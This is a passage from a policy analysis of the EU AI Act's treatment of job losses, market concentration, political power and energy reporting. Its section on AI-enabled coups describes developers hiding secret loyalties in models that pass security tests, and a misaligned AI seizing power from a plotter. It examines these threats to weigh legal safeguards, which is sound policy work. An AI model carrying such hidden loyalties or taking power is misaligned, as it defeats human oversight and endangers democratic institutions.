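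The retailer could avoid this procedure by waiting for staff to leave. If a quarter of its 400 customer service staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will lose 100 in the first year, 75 in the second and another 25 within about five months after that, removing 200 jobs without dismissing anyone. Even then, a 2002 directive still requires larger employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about how employment in the company is likely to develop and about decisions that could substantially change how work is organised. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025) revises similar rights for workers in companies that operate in several member states. Under all these laws, the employer makes the final decision.

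The EU also helps member states pay to retrain workers after large-scale job losses, through its Globalisation Adjustment Fund. Under the fund's 2021 rules, at least 200 people must normally have lost their jobs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1139* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) extends support to workers in restructuring companies who are about to lose their jobs.

Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers' rights more strongly when employers use AI, and encourage collective agreements that do the same. Without this provision, employers could have argued that the Act, as an internal-market law, blocks stricter national rules. In Germany, for example, a works council can block technology that monitors employees until the employer reaches an agreement with it, and can call in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. In companies with more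 than 20 employees, it can also negotiate compensation for people who lose their jobs in a major reorganisation.

A law that stopped companies from automating would be harder to defend, because Article 2(11) protects workers' rights, not the number of jobs. In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice also limited states' power to block layoffs. It accepted that a state may in principle require official approval for collective redundancies, but rejected a Greek law that let the authorities refuse approval on vague grounds such as labour market conditions.

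### New rules on algorithmic management

Most of the recent EU law on AI at work deals with how companies use software to manage workers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, presumes that many of their workers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. It also sets transparency duties for algorithms, which the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* page describes as the EU's first. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

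The Platform Work Directive is stricter than the AI Act on some points. The AI Act allows an online platform to use software that automatically suspends tutors with poor ratings, as long as the system meets the high-risk requirements. The directive requires a human to make that decision. But it covers only platform work, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary employer using similar software.

Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* describes two more gaps. The AI Act does not apply to management software outside its definition of AI, such as a program that follows fixed rules. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers personal data whether or not a company uses AI, and its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. But a system can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets. In an October 2026 survey cited in the article,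 42% of small and medium-sized companies said they used AI or algorithmic management.

In December 2025 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management. Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026) stresses that the resolution is a political request and creates no duties for employers. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026) notes that Parliament also used the resolution to warn of the "phasing out of certain entry-level jobs".

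The Commission plans to respond with a Quality Jobs Act. It consulted employers and trade unions for a second time between July and September 2026, and The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push* lists five areas the Act might cover: algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, enforcement, and "just" digital and green transitions. The ideas on algorithms concern transparency and excessive monitoring, and those on transitions concern skills and dialogue with unions. Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* reports that in early December 2026 the Commission was still preparing to present the proposal that month. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so even a strong proposal would not help the retailer's staff for some time.

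### Should companies have to assess job losses first?

There is a good case for keeping job loss out of the AI Act. Losing a job to an AI agent is no worse for the worker than losing it to ordinary software or to a factory abroad, and special restrictions on AI would push companies towards those alternatives. The maker of an agent also cannot know what its customers will do with it. One retailer may cut 200 jobs, while another keeps its staff and answers emails in an hour instead of a week. And if agents make the service cheaper, a government could tax part of the gain and spend it on benefits and retraining, which it couldn't do if it had blocked them. In *S&D Conference on Quality Jobs*, the Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament want binding rules on algorithmic management, but they too want to redistribute AI's productivity gains.

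This argument depends on tax and welfare policy responding. Member states control most of that policy, and on employment the EU mainly coordinates and advises. For instance, the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Recommendation on human capital in the European Union* (2026) rests on a treaty article that allows only recommendations. Social Mag points out that it gives nobody a new right to paid training. In Commission figures reported by Adevărul, 42% of people surveyed thought they needed better AI skills, but only 15% had received any training.

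An assessment before deployment could give people more time to prepare. If the retailer had to state that its agents would do the work of 200 people, its staff could look for other work or retrain, and the union could negotiate before the company signed a contract for the agents. Social Europe proposes that employers assess risks to equality, health and safety, autonomy and collective rights before they introduce a system. The list doesn't include the number of jobs, but adding it would take little extra work, since a company that buys agents to save labour has usually estimated the savings already. Early consultation can also improve the technology. In an OECD experiment at three German manufacturers, it led to designs that participants or researchers judged to improve jobs without losing the productivity gains, though three firms are too few to tell how often this would happen.

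The duty would have to fall on employers, because developers do not know their customers' plans. Employers would have reasons to give low estimates, especially if a high one led to difficult negotiations. The assessments would also miss small losses that add up. If 10,000 companies each decide not to replace two people, 20,000 jobs are gone, but no single assessment looks alarming. This is the threshold problem that Smuha described for societal harm, and better assessments by individual employers would not solve it.

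To track AI's overall effect on jobs, *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) proposes a unit in the Commission's employment department that would publish live data on junior vacancies, AI use by occupation, changes in firm structure and workers' share of GDP. It also proposes requiring AI companies to give researchers access to data on how people use their products, because employers' own reports are hard to check. Such a duty would fit the AI Act better than a jobs test for each product. Providers of general-purpose models hold much of the data and already answer to the AI Office, and they could supply it without having to predict what any customer will do.

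## Does the Act limit concentration of power?

If AI agents replace 200 people at a retailer, part of what the retailer paid them will go to the companies that supply the agents. If this happens across the economy, a few AI companies could become very rich and influential. But people who worry that AI will concentrate power can mean at least three things.

A firm has market power when it can raise prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers. A state is dependent when its hospitals, courts or tax offices run on technology from a few foreign suppliers, who could withdraw it. A small group might also use AI to seize political power, or to keep it after losing the public's consent. One kind of concentration can lead to another, since a company that dominates AI has leverage over governments, but the remedies differ. Splitting a cloud company in two might lower prices without stopping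 a president from using an army of loyal drones to stay in power.

No article of the AI Act is meant to limit concentration of power, although the Code of Practice gives it as an example of a risk that companies can consider. Several provisions relate to the problem indirectly.

| Kind of power | What the AI Act does | Other EU law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market power of firms | Passes information to competition authorities; lightens some duties for smaller firms | Competition law, merger control, the Digital Markets Act |
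| Power of foreign suppliers over states | Applies the same rules to foreign and European providers | The Digital Markets Act and the Data Act, in part; screening of foreign investment |
| Political power seized or entrenched with AI | Bans some kinds of surveillance and manipulation; regulates AI meant to influence elections; exempts military AI | Sanctions against member states that abandon democracy |

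### Rules for products, not for markets

The Act regulates which AI products companies may sell and how others may use them. Its duties depend on a product's purpose or a model's capabilities, not on its maker's market share, so one company could sell every exam-marking tool in Europe and still comply.

If a start-up builds an exam-marking tool on a licensed OpenAI model, the Act entitles the start-up to documentation about the model. It does not stop OpenAI from doubling the price, or from launching a rival tool that runs on a better version of the model than the start-up can license.

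The Act leaves such problems to competition authorities. Under Article 74(2), market surveillance authorities must report to competition authorities each year any findings that may be relevant to competition law. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, the AI Board can also cooperate with competition bodies, and the Commission must report by 2 August 2028 how many companies have entered the market and how many of them are small or medium-sized. These counts are a weak measure of market power, because a thousand new companies could all depend on the same two models. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems will also have applied for only eight months by then.

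Under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company may be dominant but may not abuse its dominance, for example by shutting out rivals. The Commission adopted new guidelines on such conduct on 3 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026). Abuse cases often take years, and rivals may have left the market before a case ends.

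Merger control can apply earlier, and it does concern market structure. On 9 September the EU's General Court upheld a decision to stop an online travel platform from buying a flight-booking agency. The purchase would have added less than 1% to the platform's market share, but it would have entrenched a dominant position. The Commission could apply the same reasoning to a dominant AI company that tried to buy a small rival. Partnerships are harder to stop. In 2024 the Commission decided not to review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger because it concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control.

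### Do compliance costs favour large firms?

A safety law can increase large firms' market power if small firms cannot afford to follow it. With the AI Act, the main worry is the quality management system that Article 17 requires from providers of high-risk systems, a set of written procedures for designing and testing a product, managing its data and correcting faults. The study behind the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that setting up a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

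Much of this cost is fixed, so it weighs more on a small company. Suppose a start-up and a large publisher both sell exam-marking tools, and each spends €250,000 on its system.

| | Start-up | Large publisher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual turnover | €2 million | €2 billion |
| Customers | 100 schools | 10,000 schools |
| Set-up cost as a share of turnover | 12.5% | 0.0125% |
| Set-up cost per school | €2,500 | €25 |

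The publisher would hardly notice the expense, while the start-up might have to raise its prices or give up on the product.

ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes a dispute that year over whether to count this cost. Ben Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, included it in an estimate of the Act's total cost. Commission staff called this misleading because most companies that make AI systems already have quality management systems. Their argument is convincing for makers of medical devices, who need such a system anyway, but much less so for a five-person company with a hiring tool, which no earlier product law required to have one. The cost would therefore fall most heavily on new companies in the Annex III areas.

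A study summarised in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Act help or hindrance SMEs* also warned that compliance could severely damage small firms. The study was based on a modelled company and the 2021 proposal for the Act. Figures from real firms will not exist until the duties apply.

Most small companies will never face these costs. SoftwareSeni's *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB and What Happens* notes that a widely quoted industry figure covers only providers of high-risk systems, and argues that it does not apply to a small business that uses OpenAI's model for a feature of its product. This is true of most features, but if the feature ranks job applicants, the business is a high-risk provider, no matter who trained the model.

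For general-purpose models, the Act mostly favours small developers, because few of them can pay for enough computing to reach the systemic-risk threshold. But a challenger that has just crossed the threshold has to evaluate and secure its model under the same article as Google, with far less revenue to pay for it.

### Relief for smaller companies

The Act has always made compliance easier for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. SMEs pay lower fees for outside conformity assessments and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI under an authority's supervision.

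The AI Omnibus went further by letting all SMEs use a simplified quality management system, previously available only to companies with fewer than ten employees. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* also lists simpler technical documentation and capped fines. Some of the relief now extends to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. In the recitals, the European Union explains that growing companies would otherwise suddenly face the rules for large ones. The trade association ACT, whose members had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies, accepts that the Omnibus addresses several of their concerns (*What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters*, 2026).

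The relief mainly reduces paperwork. Under Article 63, a company with a simplified quality system must still manage risks, check its data and arrange human oversight. The start-up's bias tests may cost about as much as the publisher's, but the start-up has a hundredth as many customers to cover that cost.

The protection against large fines also leaves out providers of general-purpose models. For most breaches involving AI systems, the lower of two limits applies to small firms, so the start-up with €2 million in turnover faces a maximum fine of 3%, or €60,000. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, has no such rule. If the start-up provided a model instead, its maximum fine would be €15 million, more than seven times its turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose that much, but an investor might still worry about it.

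On balance, the Act probably gives large firms a modest advantage in high-risk markets. It is unlikely to be a major cause of market power in AI, because training a leading model costs far more than complying with the Act.

### What the Digital Markets Act does

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) has been in force since 2022, and its main duties have applied since March 2024. It regulates "gatekeepers", large companies whose services are an important gateway between businesses and their customers. Unlike the AI Act, it bases a company's duties on its market position.

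The DMA applies only to services in ten categories, including search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it meets a test of financial size and its service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a company that falls below these thresholds after an investigation.

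A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' products. It must let other companies' services work with its own in certain ways, and let users take their data elsewhere. The Commission does not have to prove that the company abused its dominance, which avoids the slowest part of an ordinary competition case. But the gatekeeper can stay as big as it is unless it breaks the rules systematically, which means it has received at least three infringement decisions in eight years. Only then can the Commission order structural changes, such as the sale of a business.

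Generative AI is not one of the DMA's ten categories. ChatGPT has about three and a half times as many monthly EU users as the threshold requires, but this matters only if the Commission can fit ChatGPT into an existing category.

In April 2026 the Commission published its first review of the DMA and declined to add generative AI. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, reports that more than 450 contributions came in, and that AI and cloud services attracted the most interest. Respondents had three views on AI:

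- the existing rules already cover AI built into a gatekeeper's services, and the Commission only needs to enforce them;
- the DMA needs a separate category for generative AI, to stop gatekeepers from favouring their own AI products;
- any regulation of AI services under the DMA would be premature.

### Is it too early to name AI gatekeepers?

The Commission said it left the DMA's scope unchanged because two years of experience were too few to justify a broad change. Another argument against designating AI companies as gatekeepers is that they often overtake each other, and a person can try a rival chatbot in a minute. Designating today's leader might burden a company that was about to lose its lead anyway. It would also apply rules written for app stores and search engines to a product whose business model is still changing.

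The counterargument is that some markets are easy to enter only at first. Once an assistant has years of someone's messages and preferences, or a company has built all its procedures around one model, switching becomes hard. The EU is also slow to act. Cloud computing has been on the DMA's list since 2022, but no cloud provider will have to comply before 2027.

The objection is more persuasive for a stand-alone chatbot than for an assistant that Google builds into Android or Microsoft builds into Windows. With a built-in assistant, a gatekeeper can extend its existing power to AI. The Commission seems to be concentrating on such cases. Kirkwood describes a proceeding to specify how Google must give rival AI services equally effective access to Android's features. The Commission is also using ordinary competition law to investigate Google's use of online content in its AI search summaries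 and to challenge a Meta policy that keeps other companies' chatbots off WhatsApp.

The Commission is assessing whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, a category in which it has never designated a gatekeeper. If it decides that they do, it could name an AI gatekeeper without changing the law.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

Companies train and run most large AI models in data centres, and many rent the computers, which makes cloud computing a possible bottleneck for the industry. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has about 30% of the European cloud market and Microsoft Azure about 25%, according to Commission data cited in TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

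Neither service meets the DMA's numerical thresholds. Organisations buy most cloud contracts, so a hospital with 5,000 staff may count as a single customer. In November 2025 the Commission therefore opened investigations into whether to designate both services anyway.

On 25 June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that it should. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives several reasons. Both services have led the market for years, their customers find it costly to leave, and their investment seems to have outpaced that of competitors. AI adds to their lead because customers increasingly choose a cloud for its AI tools, and the two companies appear to keep much of the new demand.

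The Commission's final decision on designating AWS and Azure as gatekeepers was due around November 2026. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that a draft existed but the date could slip, which it did. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* quoted two people with knowledge of the matter who expected a decision within weeks, with extra conditions they would not describe. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) still described the designation as a plan, so the Commission had not made it by then.

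If the Commission decides before the end of December, Amazon and Microsoft will have until about June 2027 to comply. After that they could face fines of up to 10% of their global sales, or 20% for repeated breaches.

Both companies object. AWS argues that competition in Europe is healthy, that the EU's Data Act already regulates the cloud, and that more rules could deter investment. The Data Act does overlap with the DMA, and from 12 January 2027 it will ban providers from charging customers to switch to a competitor. But the French cloud company OVHcloud, quoted in TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees*, points out that the biggest obstacles are technical. Customers store data in formats that only one provider supports and train their staff on one provider's tools. OVHcloud would gain from stricter rules for its American rivals, but its point is hard to dispute, so the Data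 Act probably won't be enough by itself.

Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google Cloud, which had 14% of the global market in early 2026, compared with 21% for Microsoft's Azure. This is a reason to watch Google too, but it does little to justify leaving Azure alone.

It is also uncertain how well the DMA's duties will work for the cloud, since they were designed mainly for consumer platforms. The Commission is examining in a third investigation whether they can deal with unfair practices in the cloud market. According to Kirkwood, the outcome is not due until May 2027.

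### When a state depends on foreign suppliers

Three American companies hold more than 65% of the EU's cloud market. Suppose a member state's tax office runs its fraud-detection software on one of their clouds, and the software uses an American language model. The supplier could triple its price when the contract ends, or the US government could order it to stop the service during a trade dispute.

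The AI Act gives the tax office little protection from either. It requires foreign providers to meet the same standards as European ones, and many of them must appoint a representative in the EU whom authorities can contact. But it does not require a public body to have a second supplier or a plan in case it loses the first. Dependence could also make the Act harder to enforce. The Commission can restrict or recall a dangerous model, but it would hesitate if thousands of public bodies had no adequate substitute.

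The Commission gives Europe's "strategic autonomy" as one of its reasons for acting on the cloud. Portability rules like those in the DMA could help the tax office to move its data, but they do not create a European supplier with enough computers, so the office might well move from Amazon to Google and depend on the same foreign government as before.

The EU also has rules for screening foreign investment, and a stricter version will apply from 17 January 2028. These rules allow governments to examine a foreign company's plan to buy, for example, a European AI developer. Screening may keep a supplier under European ownership, but it does not affect a contract that a ministry has already signed with an American supplier.

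It would be unfair to blame the AI Act for much of this, because a product-safety authority cannot build data centres, and a rule that favoured European models might leave hospitals with worse software. Governments can reduce their dependence more directly through what they buy and fund.

### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

The most serious version of the worry about political power comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

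1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has so far needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police officers and officials.
2. Those people can refuse, and this protects democracies.
3. AI that surpasses people across most kinds of work could replace them.
4. A small group might gain control over such AI.
5. That group could then stage a coup with hardly any human supporters.

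Much historical evidence supports the first two steps. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power and failed within three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. Robots built to obey their commander might have carried out the attack.

Most of the argument is about the fourth step, and Davidson and colleagues describe three ways it could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the head of state. The leader of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into the company's AI systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computer systems until they were strong enough to take over.

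These routes need different safeguards. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They want governments to oversee the leading AI projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

### Objections to the coup argument

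The third step assumes a great deal, because someone has to build, charge and repair the robots, and a slow-moving military may keep human soldiers for decades. As long as the military depends on soldiers, their refusal to follow orders still matters. This is a good reason to think that a sudden military coup carried out by machines is some way off. It applies less to a government that gradually increases its control, because software could replace censors, investigators and clerks long before robots could replace an army.

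Another objection is that a parliament or a rival company could use its own AI to detect and resist an attempted coup. How much this helps depends on how far ahead the group's AI is. The two-month lead that METR estimated for the best internal models does not sound like enough to take over a country. But AI increasingly helps to develop better AI, so a company might turn a short lead into a long one. A group would not need a lead if widely used AI systems were secretly loyal to it, because it could use the systems that everybody else had already bought.

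A would-be dictator who relies on AI also has to trust it. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI, one with goals of its own, to take power instead. The plotter would have to give the AI a great deal of power and could not easily use other people to check on it. This risk might deter a cautious plotter. If a reckless one went ahead, the result could be worse than an ordinary dictatorship.

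Sharing the most capable systems widely, one of the proposed safeguards, would make it harder for one group to dominate, but it would also give more people a chance to steal the systems or use them to make weapons. Relying on independent auditors and a few trusted institutions is a reasonable compromise, though someone would still have to choose them.

History is little help in estimating how likely any of this is, because no one has yet had AI that could replace an army or a civil service. But an AI system can be safe for its user, accurate and obedient, and still be dangerous because of who controls it. The AI Act's tests for products are poorly suited to that kind of danger.

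### Which steps EU law would meet

| Step towards a coup | What EU law does |
| --- | --- |
| A leader replaces soldiers with loyal AI | The AI Act exempts purely military systems |
| A leader replaces police and officials with loyal AI | The AI Act covers civilian systems, and listed uses require human oversight |
| A developer hides a loyalty in a model | Providers must test the most advanced models and reduce systemic risks; the Commission can evaluate the models itself |
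| A few people keep a very capable model to themselves | The AI Act may not apply, and it contains no duty to share |
| The group uses AI to swing an election | High-risk duties cover AI intended for this, and the Digital Services Act covers very large platforms |
| The group takes over a member state | The other states can suspend its voting rights and block EU funds |

The human oversight rule limits concentration of power less than it appears to. Article 14 requires that people can understand, override and stop a high-risk system, which guards against the system's mistakes. A system that helps the president's party deny benefits to its opponents would still meet this requirement if the overseer were a relative of the president. The denial would violate fundamental rights, and an authority could act on that unless the president had also replaced its staff.

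The duties on systemic risk are the most useful part of the Act for dealing with secret loyalties. A hidden loyalty in a leading model could threaten public security across the EU, so it fits the definition of systemic risk fairly well. However, none of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to address clearly includes it. The closest is loss of control, which concerns people's ability to direct a model or shut it down, but a company could argue that a secretly loyal model is under control because one person controls it. The Code also requires signatories to protect their models against insiders, but this works better against a rogue engineer than against a chief executive who can dismiss the security team.

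Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act, so the company could not lawfully dismiss an engineer who discovered the loyalty and reported it to the AI Office. This protection could matter more than any audit, because a plot of this kind would be hardest to hide from the people who train the model. But it depends on people doing that work, and AI already does part of it.

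Once a group has taken over a government, the AI Act is of little use, because that government controls the national authorities that enforce most of it. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the other member states suspend a state's voting rights for serious and persistent breaches of democracy or the rule of law. All of them must first agree that the breach exists, so a single ally of the new regime could block the suspension. A 2020 regulation allows the EU to withhold money from a member state without unanimous agreement, but only if the breaches threaten the EU's budget or financial interests.

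## What does the Act require about environmental impact?

The AI Act names environmental protection among its aims in Article 1, but it sets no limit on the electricity or water that AI may use. Its main environmental duty falls on providers of general-purpose models, who must record how much energy a model consumes and give the figure to authorities that ask for it.

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. These totals cover everything that data centres do, including video streaming and banking. Data centres accounted for up to 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2024, according to an agency estimate cited in *Energy and resource efficiency*,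 a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The share can be higher in individual countries because data centres cluster. Autorité de la concurrence (2026), the French competition authority, cites a forecast by the country's grid operator that French data centres will use 19 to 28 terawatt-hours in 2035, up from about 10 in the early 2020s. That would be almost 4% of French consumption.

### How binding each provision is

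| Provision | What it covers | Does it bind companies? | Who sees the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Energy consumption of a general-purpose model | Yes | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Computing resources used to develop a high-risk system | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Authorities, on request |
| Article 40 | Technical standards on resource use | No, following a standard is voluntary | Anyone can consult a finished standard |
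| Article 95 | Codes of conduct on sustainability | No | Whoever the company chooses to tell |
| Article 112 | Commission reviews due by 2 August 2028 | No, they bind the Commission | The public, for the report on energy standards |

Annex XI requires providers to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If a provider doesn't know the figure, it may estimate it from the computing resources used. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can already fine providers of newer models.

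The standards in Article 40 are further behind. The article, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for standards on "reporting and documentation processes" to help reduce the energy and other resources a high-risk system uses over its lifetime, and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, notes that the Commission sent its request to the standards bodies in May 2023, many months before the Act was final. The bodies have not delivered the standards, so Bundesnetzagentur concludes that nobody has yet defined the detailed requirements for documenting energy efficiency. Even a finished standard could only specify how to measure a hiring tool's energy use, for example, because no article of the Act requires the tool to use less.

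Article 95 requires the AI Office and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct on matters such as energy-efficient programming. The 2028 review could matter more, because the Commission must then assess whether AI's energy use calls for further measures, "including binding measures".

### An energy field that companies can leave blank

The Code of Practice implements the Annex XI duty through the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has a field for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours and to at least two significant figures. If a provider cannot estimate the figure because a supplier of chips or computing has not given it critical information, it may enter "N/A" but must state what kind of information is missing.

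Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, considers this exemption illegal. He argues that it contradicts the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. In early 2026, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to justify that position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

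Lagodinsky's argument is stronger. When data on energy use is missing, the Act allows an estimate based on computing resources, and a company that trained a model knows roughly which chips it used and for how long. Multiplying those hours by the chips' maximum power, which the manufacturer publishes, gives a usable upper estimate. Answering "N/A" is defensible only if a cloud company has hidden even the type of hardware from its customer.

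Few people will read what the provider writes, because authorities must keep the form confidential and the information given to companies building products on the model doesn't include the energy field. The European Commission's text only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information.

### What Parliament wanted in 2023

The Act could have gone further. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of this. The Commission's 2021 proposal treated the environment mostly as something AI might help to protect and as a topic for voluntary codes, and the member states kept that approach in December 2022.

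Parliament's position of June 2023 added a good deal:

- environmental principles for developing AI;
- preferential funding for eco-friendly AI;
- compulsory reporting of energy and resource consumption;
- sustainability risk assessments for "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models;
- Commission guidance on measuring environmental impact.

In the final negotiations, Parliament and the member states dropped the principles and the explicit risk assessments. They kept compulsory reporting of energy use, in Annex XI, but not of water or other resources. They also added environmental protection to Article 1, next to fundamental rights.

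### One training run and a billion queries a day

The energy figure appears in a part of Annex XI about the "process for the development" of a model, so it most naturally covers only training. That reading leaves a large gap, because it excludes inference, the computing a model does each time it answers a query.

A rough calculation shows how much this leaves out. Training the 405-billion-parameter model used earlier to illustrate the systemic-risk threshold takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server's power.

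Chip-hours = 3.6 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 = 25 million

At one kilowatt each, the servers use 25 million kilowatt-hours, or 25 gigawatt-hours. If cooling and other overheads add 20%, the training run uses 30 gigawatt-hours.

Estimates of the energy per query differ widely. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*, cite Google's 2025 figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median text prompt to its Gemini model. They also cite outside researchers who put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 18 watt-hours for a medium-length prompt. At a billion queries a day, the totals are:

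| | 0.24 watt-hours per query | 18 watt-hours per query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per day | 0.24 gigawatt-hours | 18 gigawatt-hours |
| Time until queries have used more than training | About 4 months | Less than 2 days |
| Energy per year | 88 gigawatt-hours | 6,570 gigawatt-hours |

The Act does not clearly require anyone to record the energy used to answer queries, though even by Google's figure, a year of answering them uses almost three times as much energy as training did.

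The two columns give very different totals for ChatGPT, which handled an estimated 2.5 billion requests a day in 2025. Those requests would use about 0.2 terawatt-hours a year (0.05% of what the world's data centres used) on the lower figure and about 16 terawatt-hours (3%) on the higher one. A regulator would respond very differently to these totals, but without data from OpenAI it cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

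Part of the difference comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ebert and colleagues report that in tests by the AI Energy Score project, reasoning models used on average 30 times as much energy as models without this ability. The energy a query uses therefore depends heavily on which model answers it and how long the model works.

Greater efficiency has not reduced the total either. Google gave a figure of 0.3 watt-hours for an average web search in 2009, when people made about 792 billion searches a year. By 2025 there were about 5 trillion. If a Gemini prompt at 0.24 watt-hours lay behind each of them, the yearly total would have risen from 0.24 to 1.2 terawatt-hours, a fivefold increase despite a 20% saving per search. (Ebert and colleagues call it sixfold, but their own numbers give about five.)

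The training figure can also mislead if a company reports only the final training run, because that leaves out the failed attempts and experiments that made the model possible. In 2024, the final run accounted for 5.7% of OpenAI's computing budget, while research and development took 64.5%.

### Water, oil and other gaps

Ebert and Herbrich identify several more omissions. Providers of high-risk systems have to document computing resources but not energy use, so an authority would have to estimate the energy use. The open-source exemption is based on the assumption that open models are already transparent, but publishing a model's weights doesn't disclose how much electricity was used to train it. The Act also doesn't require reporting of water use, although many data centres use water for cooling.

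The Act also does not cover emissions that result from how AI is used. Ebert and Herbrich cite an investigation into Microsoft's efforts to sell AI to ExxonMobil for fossil fuel exploration. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so software that leads to the extraction of a million extra barrels would add about 430,000 tonnes, minus the emissions from any oil it displaces from other fields. The training run above would cause about 12,000 tonnes on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so for some products electricity is a minor part of the climate effect.

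### Could the existing text cover queries?

Ebert and Herbrich think that a generous reading of the Act would still cover the energy used to answer queries. Annexes XI and XII require providers to explain the technical means, including infrastructure, that other companies need to build the model into their products. They argue that a company cannot plan its infrastructure without knowing how much computing a query takes, so the provider should disclose this. Anyone who has the figure can then estimate the energy per query.

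This interpretation is sensible given what customers need, but the Act's wording does not clearly support it. "Infrastructure" could just as well mean a list of compatible chips. The interpretation would also require disclosure of only the energy used per query. The total depends on the number of queries, which the Act does not require anyone to report. Ebert and Herbrich admit that courts and companies might not accept their interpretation.

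The Code partly addresses this. Its form has a field for the computation a model uses on a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. But that figure also goes only to authorities, and Ebert and colleagues note that a company can leave the Code if it thinks the Code requires more than the law does. A company could reasonably argue that this field does, because the Act refers to the "process for the development" of a model.

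A cleaner solution is to amend both annexes, which Article 53(6) lets the Commission do through a delegated act in light of technological developments. Ebert and Herbrich recommend using this power to add the energy used by single queries and by all queries together. Reasoning models, which spread after the legislators had finished the Act, are a good example of such a technological development.

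In spring 2026, the Commission consulted companies on how to measure AI's energy consumption and emissions during both training and use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the results will feed into a measurement framework for the Act and possibly an energy label for AI.

### A sustainability impact assessment

A duty to report energy use does not oblige anyone to reduce it. Ebert and Herbrich therefore argue that Articles 9 and 55 already require providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk to consider the environment when they assess risks.

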